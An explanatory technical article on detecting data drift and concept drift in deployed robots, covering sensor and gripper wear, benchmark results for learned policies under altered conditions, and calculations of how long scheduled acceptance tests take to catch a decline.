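# Monitoring deployed robots for data drift and concept drift

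## What drift is, and how a robot changes after it has passed its test

Drift is a lasting change, after a robot has gone into service, in the data the robot receives or in what it should do with them. It affects factory arms, mobile robots, drones and automated vehicles. After a robot passes its test and starts work, its lenses collect dirt, its gripper pads wear smooth, a knock shifts a camera by a few millimetres, and the warehouse changes its lamps or suppliers. The robot gets worse even though its software hasn't changed, often too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next. Monitoring for drift means looking for these changes in the robot's data between formal tests.

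Many robots now depend on learned components, which are mathematical functions whose settings are fitted to examples. A learned component takes sensor readings and produces either an estimate ("the near edge of the box is 62 cm away") or an action ("move the gripper here, turn it this far, close it"). Some robots use a learned model only to locate the object and leave the motion to conventional software. Others go from image to motion in one step, using a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, describe two common kinds of policy. Vision-language-action policies such as RT-2 and OpenVLA turn a camera image and a written command into discrete output codes, for instance a target position for the gripper. Diffusion-based policies generate a continuous path by removing noise from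 it over several passes.

These functions mostly stay fixed after release, while the robot's hardware ages. Classical robot software often corrects for routine physical change by re-estimating the robot's state as it runs. Grover and colleagues point out that a fixed learned model usually has no equally direct way to do this.

A little arithmetic explains why a pass mark holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose that each possible input x turns up with probability P(x), and that the robot fails on it with probability e(x). The overall failure rate is then the average of e(x), weighted by how often each input occurs:

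failure rate = sum over all x of P(x) × e(x)

An acceptance test estimates this average for the inputs the testers chose and the hardware's condition that week. In an invented example, a picking robot lifts boxes out of a bin 1,000 times a day. Its failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, reaching 4% after 100 days. At the start, 10% of the boxes are glossy and the rest are matt, and the robot fails on 11% of the glossy boxes and 1% of the matt ones. If the share of glossy boxes grows to 30%, the overall failure rate becomes 4%, although the robot handles each kind of box as well as before. If the mix stays the same but worn fingers raise the failure rates to 13% for glossy boxes and 3% for matt ones, the overall rate is also 4%. In both cases the operator counts about 40 failures a day, up from 20, and cannot tell from the count alone whether to retrain the model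 or replace the fingers.

A model can perform much worse in service than it did in testing. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examined sensor-based AI in two mines, using data spanning nearly three years. The usual laboratory test shuffles the recordings and sets some aside, so the test data come from the same devices and period as the training data. That test overstated deployment scores by up to 0.41, and the models that ranked best on it were not reliably the best underground. The study concerns sensing rather than robot motion, but a robot's learned components take in the same sort of data.

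The evidence on robots themselves is less exact. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that long deployments reveal reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely expose, and recommends logging missed dockings and network drops from the start. Harder tests help only partly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, changes the working conditions before or during an episode (one complete attempt at a task), but wear builds up over thousands of episodes.

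### Input shift and concept drift

The drift literature writes X for the input and Y for the correct output. P(X) describes how often different inputs occur. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes which output is correct for a given input. Multiplied together they give P(X,Y), the full description of what the robot faces. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, define drift as a difference in P(X,Y) between two times. Since P(X,Y) is a product, at least one of its factors must have changed:

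- Input shift is a change in P(X). Other names for it are data drift and covariate shift.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X).

Writers use these terms inconsistently. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues (2014) use "concept drift" primarily for a changed relation between input and output, which they also call real concept drift. They call a change in P(X) virtual drift, and list several conflicting earlier meanings of that term. Other writers call any change in P(X,Y) concept drift. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to what a paper means than the name.

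A dirty lens is the standard example of input shift. Dust makes the camera's images paler and less sharp than most of the images the policy was trained and tested on, but the box is in the same place and the right way to grip it has not changed.

A worn finger, by contrast, changes the correct action (Y) but not the image (X). The camera delivers the same image of the same box as it did last year, but the smooth pad slips at the old grip, so the robot now needs to squeeze tighter or grasp the box at another point. Software that compared only this month's images with last year's would miss the change, which shows in whether the picks succeed.

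Whether a change appears as data drift or concept drift depends on what the robot records. Bayram and colleagues use the term hidden context for a factor that influences the right answer but is missing from the model's inputs. In their example, a model that predicts temperature from place and date alone goes wrong as the climate changes. Finger wear is hidden context for a policy that works from a camera. If the inputs also include force readings, the same wear may show up as a change in P(X). *FactoryBench* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared sensor readings from a KUKA industrial arm in healthy episodes and in episodes with a deliberate mechanical disturbance. The disturbance visibly shifted the readings, more on some joints than on others because its angle loaded them unequally. Ordinary wear may well shift them less.

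One cause can also change both factors. If a camera mount slips, the rim of the bin moves in every image, which is input shift. Each spot in the image also now corresponds to a different physical position, so the correct reach for the same image changes, which is concept drift. Dirt on a lens can also change both. Gama and colleagues describe Stanley, the driverless car that won a long-distance off-road race in 2005 and judged by colour which ground it could drive on. They count dust or dirt on its camera, along with lighting and surface material, among the factors that affected the concept itself, because a film of dirt can change which colours in the image mean drivable ground. The lens and finger examples separate the two changes to explain the terms, but Bayram and colleagues note that in practice they often happen together.

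### How change unfolds over time

Drift can be sudden. Gama and colleagues give the example of a replacement sensor with a different calibration, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds rapid equipment failure. Drift can also be incremental, passing through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears and loses accuracy. The picking robot's decline is incremental, with its expected number of failures rising from 20 one day to 20.2 the next.

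In the literature, "gradual" drift has a narrower meaning than the everyday word suggests. The old and new conditions alternate, and the new one appears more and more often until it has taken over. For example, a supplier might phase in a slicker coating that looks just like the old one. Each carton has either the old coating or the new, and the share of cartons that need a firmer grip rises week by week.

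*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) distinguishes incremental drift from gradual drift mathematically, using θ for the current concept, the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. In incremental drift, θ changes by a small amount at each step, θ(t) = θ(t−1) + Δ. In gradual drift, the old and new rules are both fixed, and the probability that the next example follows the new one rises from 0 to 1. Neither process has to be smooth or move in only one direction. Operators who want to know whether a robot is wearing out seldom need this distinction, so from here on "gradual" means any slow change.

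Recurring drift happens when an earlier condition returns. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the difference between workdays and weekends in public transport. For a robot under a skylight, low winter sun returns every year. If the operator compares the robot's data only with summer recordings, the change in light will look like a fault every December.

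Whether a change counts as sudden depends on the time limit chosen. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) bases its definitions on explicit limits for how long a condition must hold to count as stable, how quickly a change must finish to count as abrupt, and how brief a departure must be to count as a "blip". If an operator checks the data once a week, a mount that shifts gradually over one afternoon counts as a sudden change.

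A slow cause can have a sudden effect, too. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) describe a bolt that loosens over a long period but still holds, then falls out. The robot's success rate would look normal until the bolt fell out. They add that well-engineered robots often compensate for small errors, which hides a decline until they can no longer compensate.

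### Why one odd reading is not drift

Even a robot that is working perfectly will meet some anomalies, such as a flash of glare that spoils one image or a crushed box that slips from its fingers. Drift is a change in how often things happen, so it can't be observed in a single event. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the condition behind the data is visible only indirectly, through samples. Luo and colleagues conclude that without several samples, there is arguably no way to tell a changed distribution from a rare event.

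The picking robot makes a thousand picks a day. If its true failure rate is 2%, it averages 20 failures a day, and chance alone typically moves that count by four or five in either direction. A day with 25 failures is therefore unremarkable, but twenty such days in a row would suggest that the failure rate had risen. Some definitions of drift require the change to persist. Bayram and colleagues report one in which the new condition must last for at least two points in time. This rules out a momentary disturbance, but it is a very weak requirement for a robot that makes so many picks.

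A drift detector is therefore the wrong tool for stopping a robot in the middle of a bad grasp, and Luo and colleagues say theirs is not meant for sudden events within an episode. The right tool is a failure monitor, a model that watches a single episode and warns when that episode is about to fail. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) observes that engineers generally fit failure monitors before deployment and then leave them fixed, so their warnings can become less reliable as the robot changes.

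### How a robot's actions change its later inputs

A robot's actions affect its next inputs, which is rarely true of a program that sorts photographs. This makes it harder to separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). Suppose a worn finger lets a box slip, and the box lands across two others. The next image shows a kind of jumble that was rare when the fingers were new. The policy is more likely to fail on the jumble, and each failure disturbs the bin further. Concept drift in the hand has now caused input shift at the camera, and an engineer who looks only at the images may retrain the vision model instead of replacing the fingers. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists the states that a policy reaches through its own mistakes as a source of shifted data, along with worn pads, loose camera mounts and new objects.

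The loop can also slow recovery. Some policies carry an internal estimate of the robot's state from one moment to the next. Grover and colleagues explain that when drift pushes this estimate away from the true state, it also makes later observations less useful for correcting the estimate. People are part of the loop too. If an attendant straightens the bin after every failed pick, the images may look ordinary for months while failures accumulate.

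### Scheduled tests and continuous monitoring

The established safeguard is scheduled re-validation, which means repeating the same acceptance tests at regular intervals, say every three months. Its strength is that the testers control the conditions and know the right answers. It gives no information about how the robot performs between tests or in conditions the tests don't cover.

A drift monitor, which works in those gaps, is software that compares a robot's current data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ. Reference data are recordings from a time when the robot was shown to be working well, and they need not be its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a paper on drones, defines shift as a departure from the training data and gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that meets coastal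 scenes unlike its training images. Such a drone's images could differ from its training images on its first flight, and it could still pass its acceptance test. Nothing would have drifted yet, but a monitor that used the training images as reference data might raise an alarm from the first day.

One measure of a monitor's performance is how often it raises false alarms, which are alarms raised when the change it is built to detect has not occurred. By this definition, a monitor for input shift is right to raise an alarm about new ceiling lamps, even if the robot picks as well as before. Not every source uses the term this way. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) warns that harmless drift may trigger false alarms and force needless, resource-intensive adaptation.

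Detection delay is the time, or the number of episodes, between the start of a change and the alarm. If the picking robot begins to decline today and the alarm comes in 30 days, the delay is 30 days, or 30,000 picks. By then the robot has failed on about 93 more boxes than it would have at its original rate.

Shortening the delay usually means accepting more false alarms. Luo and colleagues set their detector so that, if there was no shift, it had at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm. They could not give a similar guarantee for the delay, because a small enough shift is very hard to tell from chance, and only a detector that sounded constantly would be sure to catch it promptly.

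## List what can change: ageing sensors, worn parts and new surroundings

Before choosing what to record, an operator needs a list of what could change on a particular robot at its site. One way to make the list is to follow a single pick from start to finish. Light reaches the camera, software turns the image into a command, the joints carry out the command, the fingers close on a box, and a conveyor or a person takes the box away. For each step, the operator can list the parts that age, the settings that people alter and the conditions that nobody controls.

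For each cause, the list should give the physical process, its usual pace and whether it produces input shift, concept drift or both.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the hardware faults of a simulated robot arm by whether they change its camera images. It calls a fault observable if it changes at least one image while the arm and objects stay still, and latent if it changes none. A twisted camera bracket is observable, and a motor that carries out every command 10% too strongly is latent. Worn gripper pads are in between because they are visible only in close-up images from a camera on the wrist. These labels cover only cameras, so motor current or force readings may still reveal a latent fault.

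### Sensors

Pixels in an image sensor go bad one at a time. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews the evidence, which forensic analysts use to estimate the age of photographs. The usual defect is a hot pixel, which gives a signal even in the dark. It appears abruptly, between one image and the next, and normally lasts as long as the sensor. The number of defects grows linearly, by 0.035 a month per megapixel in one study the paper cites. At that rate, a two-megapixel camera would gain less than one bad pixel a year.

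Camera sensors with smaller pixels develop defects faster. In an empirical formula for the sensor type used in most current cameras, the number of new defects per square millimetre per year is proportional to S^(−3.03) × ISO^0.506, where S is the pixel width and ISO is the camera's light sensitivity setting. Halving the pixel width therefore multiplies the defects by about eight. When Jöchl and Uhl checked the formula against eight photographic cameras, it fitted only partly. For one compact camera, it predicted a growth rate of 3, but they observed 14 and later 9. Neutrons from cosmic rays seem to be the main cause of the defects, so a spare camera develops them in storage too.

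A few bad pixels among millions would rarely cause a robot to fail a pick, but they can still make drift monitoring less reliable, because hot pixels stand out more at long exposures and high sensitivity. In one study, raising the ISO from 100 to 1600 increased the number of noticeable defects from 34 to 250. If a camera automatically raises its sensitivity as winter light fades, years of accumulated defects could show up within a few weeks.

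Dirt on the lens usually matters more. A film of dust or grease scatters light and lowers the contrast of the whole image. A speck is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred spot that stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Flour or mud can cover a lens within hours, while a camera in a clean electronics plant may stay clear for months. Wiping removes the dirt, but grit under the cloth can leave permanent scratches, which may show only as streaks of glare when a lamp faces the lens.

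Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, often sends and receives its light through the same window. If a film of dirt lets through 80% of the light, only 64% remains after both passes. Dark and distant objects disappear from the data first. A gap in the readings that used to mean open floor may now mean a dark pallet, so a dirty lidar window can cause concept drift as well as input shift.

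Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration. Their typical fault is bias, a small reading when there should be none, which varies with temperature and age. The robot adds up the readings over time, so the errors accumulate. If a gyroscope reads 0.01 degrees per second while a mobile robot drives straight ahead at 1 m/s, after a minute the robot's heading estimate is off by 0.6 degrees and its position estimate is about 31 cm off to one side. Most mobile robots use landmarks or other sensors to correct such errors, and the correction can hide the growing bias.

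Force sensors develop zero drift, which means they show a force when nothing is touching them. If a gripper's sensor reads 2 N when the gripper is empty, a command to grip with 20 N produces only 18 N. Resetting the sensor to zero before each pick removes the error, provided the gripper is empty at that moment.

### A camera turned by 1 degree

Suppose that someone knocks the camera above the picking robot's bin and turns it by 1 degree. On a bracket 40 mm wide, one edge has to move by only 0.7 mm for this to happen. The displacement at the target is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle:

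0.8 m × tan(1°) = 0.8 m × 0.01746 ≈ 14 mm

Before the knock, a box in the centre of the image was directly below the camera. Now a box that produces the same image is 14 mm to one side. As with the slipped mount described earlier, the same image now requires a different reach, but the policy has not changed, so it sends the gripper to the old spot. If the open fingers have 10 mm to spare on each side of the box, one of them lands on the box.

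If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, everything near the centre also moves by about 19 pixels. The boxes are arranged differently every time, so their positions are little help in detecting this shift, but the rim of the bin should stay still, so any movement of it in the image is easy to measure.

The error grows with distance. It would be about 5 mm for a wrist camera 0.3 m from its target, and about half a metre for a vehicle's camera viewing an object 30 m ahead. Some policies can correct part of the error while the robot moves, because the gripper and the object appear in the same image.

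### Joints, grippers and batteries

Friction in a robot's joints changes as gears and bearings wear, but also with speed, direction, load and temperature, so higher friction alone does not prove wear. In *Learning-Based Adaption of Robotic Friction Models*, Scholl, Iskandar and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict friction in the joints of a lightweight KUKA arm. On movements like those in its training data, the average error for one joint was 0.79 newton-metres (Nm). When the arm moved several joints together under an uneven load, the error rose to 2.40 Nm. The new movements and load could explain the increase without any ageing.

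Temperature changes can look like wear. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a difference of 50 °C changed the friction parameters by 40 to 60%, and temperature changes moved the tool of one ABB arm by 0.441 mm. That movement is far smaller than the 14 mm from the turned camera, but it could matter in precise assembly. In the paper's own experiments, the grease in a large robot gearbox warmed from about 20 °C to 50 °C as the gearbox ran, and the researchers left the gearbox idle for more than 12 hours before each new run. A robot on a single daytime shift could go through much of this cycle daily, so an operator who compared cold mornings with warm afternoons would find a difference even in a new robot.

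Wear also widens the gaps between gear teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns through the gap before the arm follows, an effect known as backlash or play. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulate this effect in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*. In their simulation, the arm stays still until the motor's angle differs from the arm's by more than B, which is half the width of the gap. The arm can lag by up to B, in a direction that depends on how it last moved. A lag of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder displaces a hand 0.8 m away by about 1.4 mm. A sensor on the motor side of the gearbox cannot measure this lag.

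A gripper has to squeeze harder as its pads wear smooth. Two fingers can hold a box if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient between pad and cardboard, N is the force from each finger, and mg is the weight of the box. A half-kilogram box weighs about 4.9 N. If wear reduces μ from 0.6 to 0.3, the force each finger needs to apply doubles from 4.1 N to 8.2 N, and it is higher still if the arm accelerates quickly. Dust or oil on the pads can have the same effect, but cleaning reverses it.

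Batteries lose capacity as they age, and their voltage drops further under load. A drone may then climb more slowly for the same command, and a mobile robot may struggle on a ramp it used to climb. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulates weak motors by lowering their capacity as the voltage falls. The capacity factor starts to drop below a normalised voltage of 0.90 and reaches 0.1 at 0.50, but the paper presents these curves as controlled test conditions, not as a calibrated model of any particular robot. The list for a fixed arm on mains power can omit batteries.

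### Surroundings, people and software

A robot in perfect condition can still drift when its surroundings change. Light varies with the hour, the season and the lamps. Dust on a floor reduces traction, so a mobile robot travels a shorter distance on the same wheel command. Moving a rack makes an old map wrong. New products may look unfamiliar, need a different grip, or both. The list should include planned events such as a change of supplier, a refit or a holiday rush, because their dates are often known in advance.

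People also adapt to robots. Warehouse staff may notice that the robot struggles with soft bags and start setting them aside. The failure rate then falls, although the robot is no better at picking bags, and rises again when a new colleague leaves the soft bags in. Pedestrians who learn that an automated vehicle always yields may step into the road sooner. A person standing at the kerb is then more likely to cross than before, so the same camera image may call for earlier braking.

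Software updates can also change a robot overnight. New camera firmware that alters the exposure or compression of images causes input shift. A new motor controller that responds more strongly to each command causes concept drift, since the same image now requires a smaller command. Replacing the policy changes neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) at first, but it changes e(x), the robot's failure rate on each input in the earlier formula. It can also make the old reference data misleading, because the robot moves differently under the new policy and its camera therefore records different images.

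### How far such changes lower success

Several 2026 benchmarks measure how much worse learned policies perform when researchers alter the robot or its surroundings. Many of them use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight of these tasks. Twenty-two kinds of change, present from the start of each episode, lowered average success by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, depending on the policy. Another 20 kinds, which began partway through an episode, lowered success by 26.5 points on average.

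The changes present from the start are closer to drift, since a slipped camera is already out of place when the next pick begins. The timing can affect performance greatly, as one policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of episodes when the camera was displaced from the start and in 60.8% when it moved during the episode.

The averages also hide large differences between policies. The table below gives success rates for three of them, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. π0.5 and X-VLA are vision-language-action policies, while FastWAM builds on a model that learns how scenes change over time.

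| Condition in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | π0.5 | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 93.3% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| New texture on the work surface | 94.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images | 91.7% | 97.9% | 9.8% |
| Robot calibration offset | 90.8% | 35.8% | 89.9% |
| Different object to pick up | 51.3% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| Displaced or miscalibrated camera | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |
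| Changed timing of control | 0.8% | 71.7% | 2.8% |

Of the changes tested, degraded images are the closest to a dirty lens. They barely affected π0.5 but made FastWAM fail almost completely, so an operator cannot rank the listed causes without knowing which policy the robot runs. A fixed delay, or a change in how often the robot acts or replans, left 15 of the 17 policies with success rates of 5% or less. This is relevant to software updates, which can change a robot's timing.

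Changes that occur together can reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of episodes when the researchers changed the fit and position of the object relative to its container, and in 92.5% when they changed an object's appearance. When they made both changes, it succeeded in only 12.5%, compared with about 65% if the two effects were independent.

Cui and colleagues show the effect of small changes better, because they increased each fault in five steps. They altered 11 hardware properties and ran nine policies through 881,500 simulated episodes. For the eight policies that completed every group of tasks, average success was 93.2% with unaltered hardware. It fell to 91.4% at the mildest step, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. The camera twist ranged from 2 degrees at the mildest step to 25 degrees at the harshest. A 25-degree twist resembles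 a new installation more than gradual drift.

The loss at the mildest step is negligible by the paper's statistical criterion, a margin of 5%. But failures rose from 6.8% to 8.6%, an increase of about a quarter, which might matter to someone who has to clear up after the robot.

Their results also show why it matters whether a change affects the images or the motion. Extra training on altered images raised one policy's average success under camera twists from 70.1% to 86.7%. The training did not help with errors in the calibration between camera and arm, where success was 67.3% without it and 66.3% with it. Noise in the arm's reported position had little effect while the arm still moved correctly, apparently because the policies located the arm from camera images. When the same noise reached the motor controller and disturbed the motion, one policy's success fell from 96% to 47% at an error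 of 2 cm. On a real arm, a faulty joint sensor may well send bad readings to both the policy and the controller.

Changes in camera position repeatedly lower success rates in tests, but the size of the loss varies widely. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 lost 16 percentage points at unfamiliar camera positions in another simulator, with four camera views, whereas a policy designed for such changes lost less than one. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a different policy fell 78.8 points to 9.8% when camera positions changed. In a real-robot test in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained on several viewpoints placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts from an unfamiliar one. An improved method succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts at that task and in all 30 at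 moving a laptop lid, which demands less precision. These studies differ too much in camera displacement, views and tasks to give a general loss per degree.

Researchers choose the size of these simulated disturbances rather than measuring it on ageing robots, and they usually apply the disturbances at full strength from the first second. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary friction, stiffness or damping. Cui and colleagues made the gripper pads up to 25% smaller or larger, but wear can also make a pad slippery without changing its size much. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that large shifts of the robot's base can leave the simulated arm embedded in its surroundings, which limits the success of any policy.

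Lee and colleagues come closer to real wear. Their benchmark, RoboStress, combines established models of friction, backlash and flexing joints, although they still chose the severity. They also tested two physical arms with different histories of use. Correcting the commands for errors in the motion raised average success by more than 30 percentage points on each arm. That figure measures the benefit of the correction, and the loss due to wear could be larger or smaller.

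An operator also needs to know how fast the change happens to turn a benchmark result into a forecast. If a bracket slips by 0.1 degrees a month, it will take 20 months to reach the 2-degree twist in the mildest step of *LIBERO-RIG*. A knock from a passing forklift could twist it that far in a second. Maintenance records are a good source for such rates because they show how often technicians had to clean, tighten or replace each part.

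### Table of causes

Except for the pixel rate, the rates of change in the table below are rough estimates that an operator should replace with figures from the site. The last column matters because technicians often service a robot just before its scheduled test, so the test measures the robot in better condition than it was in while working the day before.

| Cause | Typical pace | Kind of drift | Reversible? | Would cleaning or recalibration before a test hide it? |
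|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pixels | 0.035 a month per megapixel in one study | Input shift | Rarely in practice | Yes, if the camera fills in bad pixels |
| Dirt on a lens or lidar window | Hours to months | Input shift, and concept drift where dirt hides objects | Yes | Yes |
| Scratched lens | Sudden, or slow with repeated wiping | Mainly input shift | Only by replacement | No |
| Camera out of alignment | Sudden, or over weeks | Both | Yes | Yes |
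| Bias in inertial sensors | Minutes to months | Both | Usually | Yes |
| Zero drift in force sensors | Hours to months | Both | Usually | Yes |
| Gearbox temperature | Minutes to hours, often daily | Concept drift, and input shift in motor readings | Yes, without repair | No, but always testing at one temperature would |
| Joint friction and gearbox play | Months to years | Concept drift, and input shift in motor readings | By repair or replacement | Partly: recalibration corrects fixed offsets but not play |
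| Worn gripper pads | Weeks to months | Concept drift | By replacement | Cleaning may hide part of it, and new pads all of it |
| Weaker battery | Months to years | Concept drift, and input shift in voltage readings | By replacement | No, but a full charge might |
| Light and seasons | Hours to a year | Mainly input shift | Often returns by itself | No, but fixed test lighting would |
| Dust on the floor | Days to weeks | Both | Yes | Yes, if someone sweeps the test area |
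| Altered layout | Sudden | Both | Sometimes | No, but a separate test area would |
| New products | Sudden, or over weeks | Input shift, often with concept drift | Seldom | No, but testing with old products would |
| People who adapt to the robot | Weeks to months | Both | Seldom | No, but a test without those people would |
| Software update | Sudden | Either or both | Usually, by restoring the old version | Sometimes: recalibration may correct positions but not timing |

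## Work out what a scheduled test will miss

A scheduled test can miss a slow decline because it has too few trials to tell a real change from chance, because months pass between tests, or because the test conditions are cleaner or less varied than the real work. An operator can calculate the effect of small tests and long gaps before buying monitoring software. The effect of unrealistic conditions is harder to estimate, and extra trials do not reduce it.

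### A test of 200 picks

Suppose that every 90 days testers run the picking robot through 200 picks and fail it if 9 or more go wrong. At its original failure rate of 2%, the robot averages 4 failures per test, but the limit has to be higher because a robot whose failure rate hasn't changed will sometimes exceed 4 by chance.

If each pick fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k failures in n picks is

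P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

The robot passes the test if it has 8 or fewer failures, so its chance of failing the test is 1 minus the sum of P(0) to P(8). At the original rate, q = 0.02, the sum is 0.980, so the robot fails 2.0% of tests.

By day 90, the failure rate has risen by 0.02 percentage points a day to 3.8%. The probabilities of 0 to 8 failures are now 0.04%, 0.34%, 1.34%, 3.49%, 6.80%, 10.52%, 13.51%, 14.79% and 14.09%. They add up to 64.9%, so the test has a 35.1% chance of catching the decline. Although the failure rate has almost doubled, the robot still averages 7.6 failures in 200 picks, which is below the limit.

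| Day of test | Failure rate | Average failures in 200 picks | Chance of failing the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0 | 2.0% |
| 90 | 3.8% | 7.6 | 35.1% |
| 180 | 5.6% | 11.2 | 79.3% |
| 270 | 7.4% | 14.8 | 96.4% |

The chance that the robot passes on both day 90 and day 180 is 0.649 × 0.207, or about 13%. If nobody repairs it, it first fails a test after 161 days on average. By day 180 it has failed on about 3,260 more boxes than it would have at its original rate.

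### How many trials robot researchers need

Researchers who compare robot policies have the same problem, usually with fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points with 10 trials and 6 points with 100, for success rates near 90%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for reporting a single success rate, which keeps the margin to 10 points in the worst case. Margins shrink as the success rate approaches 100%. For the picking robot, 200 picks at a 2% failure rate give a margin of roughly 2 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point decline by day 90.

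Comparing two measured rates takes more trials than comparing one with a fixed limit, because chance affects both. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, and the analysis gave an 11% probability that the second policy was better. *Physical AI* notes that a result of 60% against 70% over 20 trials may be noise. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would take about 356 trials of each policy. An operator who compares this quarter's 200 picks with last quarter's has the same problem, so it is better to compare each test with a limit based on a well-measured original rate.

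Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of real-robot trials at 10 to 60 per setting. One of their experiments resembles a drift test because it ran the same policy under two sets of conditions. The robot had to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded 68% of the time when distracting objects were present in about 20% of trials, and 59% of the time when they were present in about 40%. With 100 trials per setting, none of the statistical methods could establish that the second setting was harder. If the measured rates were the true ones, the experimenters would have needed to allow for about 500 trials per setting.

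Testers can save trials by scoring partial progress and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) keep a running evidence value that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen before the pair is run. They declare the first policy better if the evidence value reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false conclusion to 5%. On five real-robot tasks, the method with partial scores needed about 45% fewer trials than a fixed 50 per policy. After 50 trials per policy, one of the five comparisons was still undecided with partial scores, compared with three when trials were scored only as success or failure.

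A partial score for the picking robot might record when a box slipped but stayed in the fingers. These near misses could reveal a worn pad before the failure count does. Early stopping helps most when the decline is large, since a test can use all its planned trials when the decline is small.

### How long a lasting fault goes unnoticed

Now suppose that the picking robot's failure rate jumps from 2% to 3.8% at a random moment between tests and stays there. Let T be the interval between tests and p the probability that one test catches the fault. The next test is T/2 away on average. If the tests are independent, it takes 1/p tests on average to catch the fault, so (1 − p)/p tests miss it first, and each miss adds another T to the delay:

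mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

With T = 90 days and p = 0.3507, the average delay is 45 + 90 × 0.6493/0.3507, or about 212 days. At 18 extra failures a day, the robot fails on about 3,800 more boxes before a test detects the fault. Some delays would be much longer, since in 18% of cases the robot would pass four tests in a row after the jump.

This result has long been known in factory quality control, where inspectors sample a production line at regular intervals. Singh and Khanday, in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate a 1956 model by Duncan in which the delay is the interval multiplied by (1/p − 1/2), plus a small correction. Without the correction, this is the same formula rearranged. The correction is needed because a fault is slightly more likely to begin early in an interval than late. It adds less than two days for a robot that suffers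 one such jump a year.

The formula holds only if testers judge each test on its own results. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) shows that a popular extension of the formula to methods that carry earlier results forward could misstate the average running cost by up to 20%. The formula also doesn't fit a gradual decline, because p then rises from one test to the next. That is why the slow decline above took 161 days to catch and the jump takes 212, although both reach a rate of 3.8%.

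The delay gets much longer if testers take the common-sense step of repeating any failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. A robot with a 3.8% failure rate then has to fail the test twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.3507², or 12%, and the mean delay rises to 687 days. Snyder and colleagues warn more generally in their 2025 paper that if testers add trials to a fixed-size test after seeing the result, its stated error rates no longer apply.

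Engineers who maintain safety equipment routinely calculate how long faults stay hidden. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a system that is unable to respond 0.27% of the time on average, or about 118 hours over five years. Documented cases of robots that declined unnoticed between tests would be more direct evidence, but they are scarce, so the case against long gaps between tests rests mainly on such calculations.

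### What more trials or shorter gaps would buy

The table compares six test plans for the same jump to 3.8%. The plan in the first row is the original one.

| Test plan | Test picks a year | Average time between failed tests for a healthy robot | Chance that one test catches the jump | Mean delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 picks every 90 days, fail at 9 | 810 | 12 years | 35% | 212 days |
| 200 picks every 90 days, fail at 7 | 810 | 2.3 years | 64% | 96 days |
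| 67 picks every 30 days, fail at 5 | 820 | 7.4 years | 11% | 255 days |
| 200 picks every 30 days, fail at 9 | 2,430 | 4.1 years | 35% | 71 days |
| 600 picks every 90 days, fail at 20 | 2,430 | 12 years | 75% | 74 days |
| 1,000 picks every 90 days, fail at 30 | 4,060 | 12 years | 92% | 52 days |

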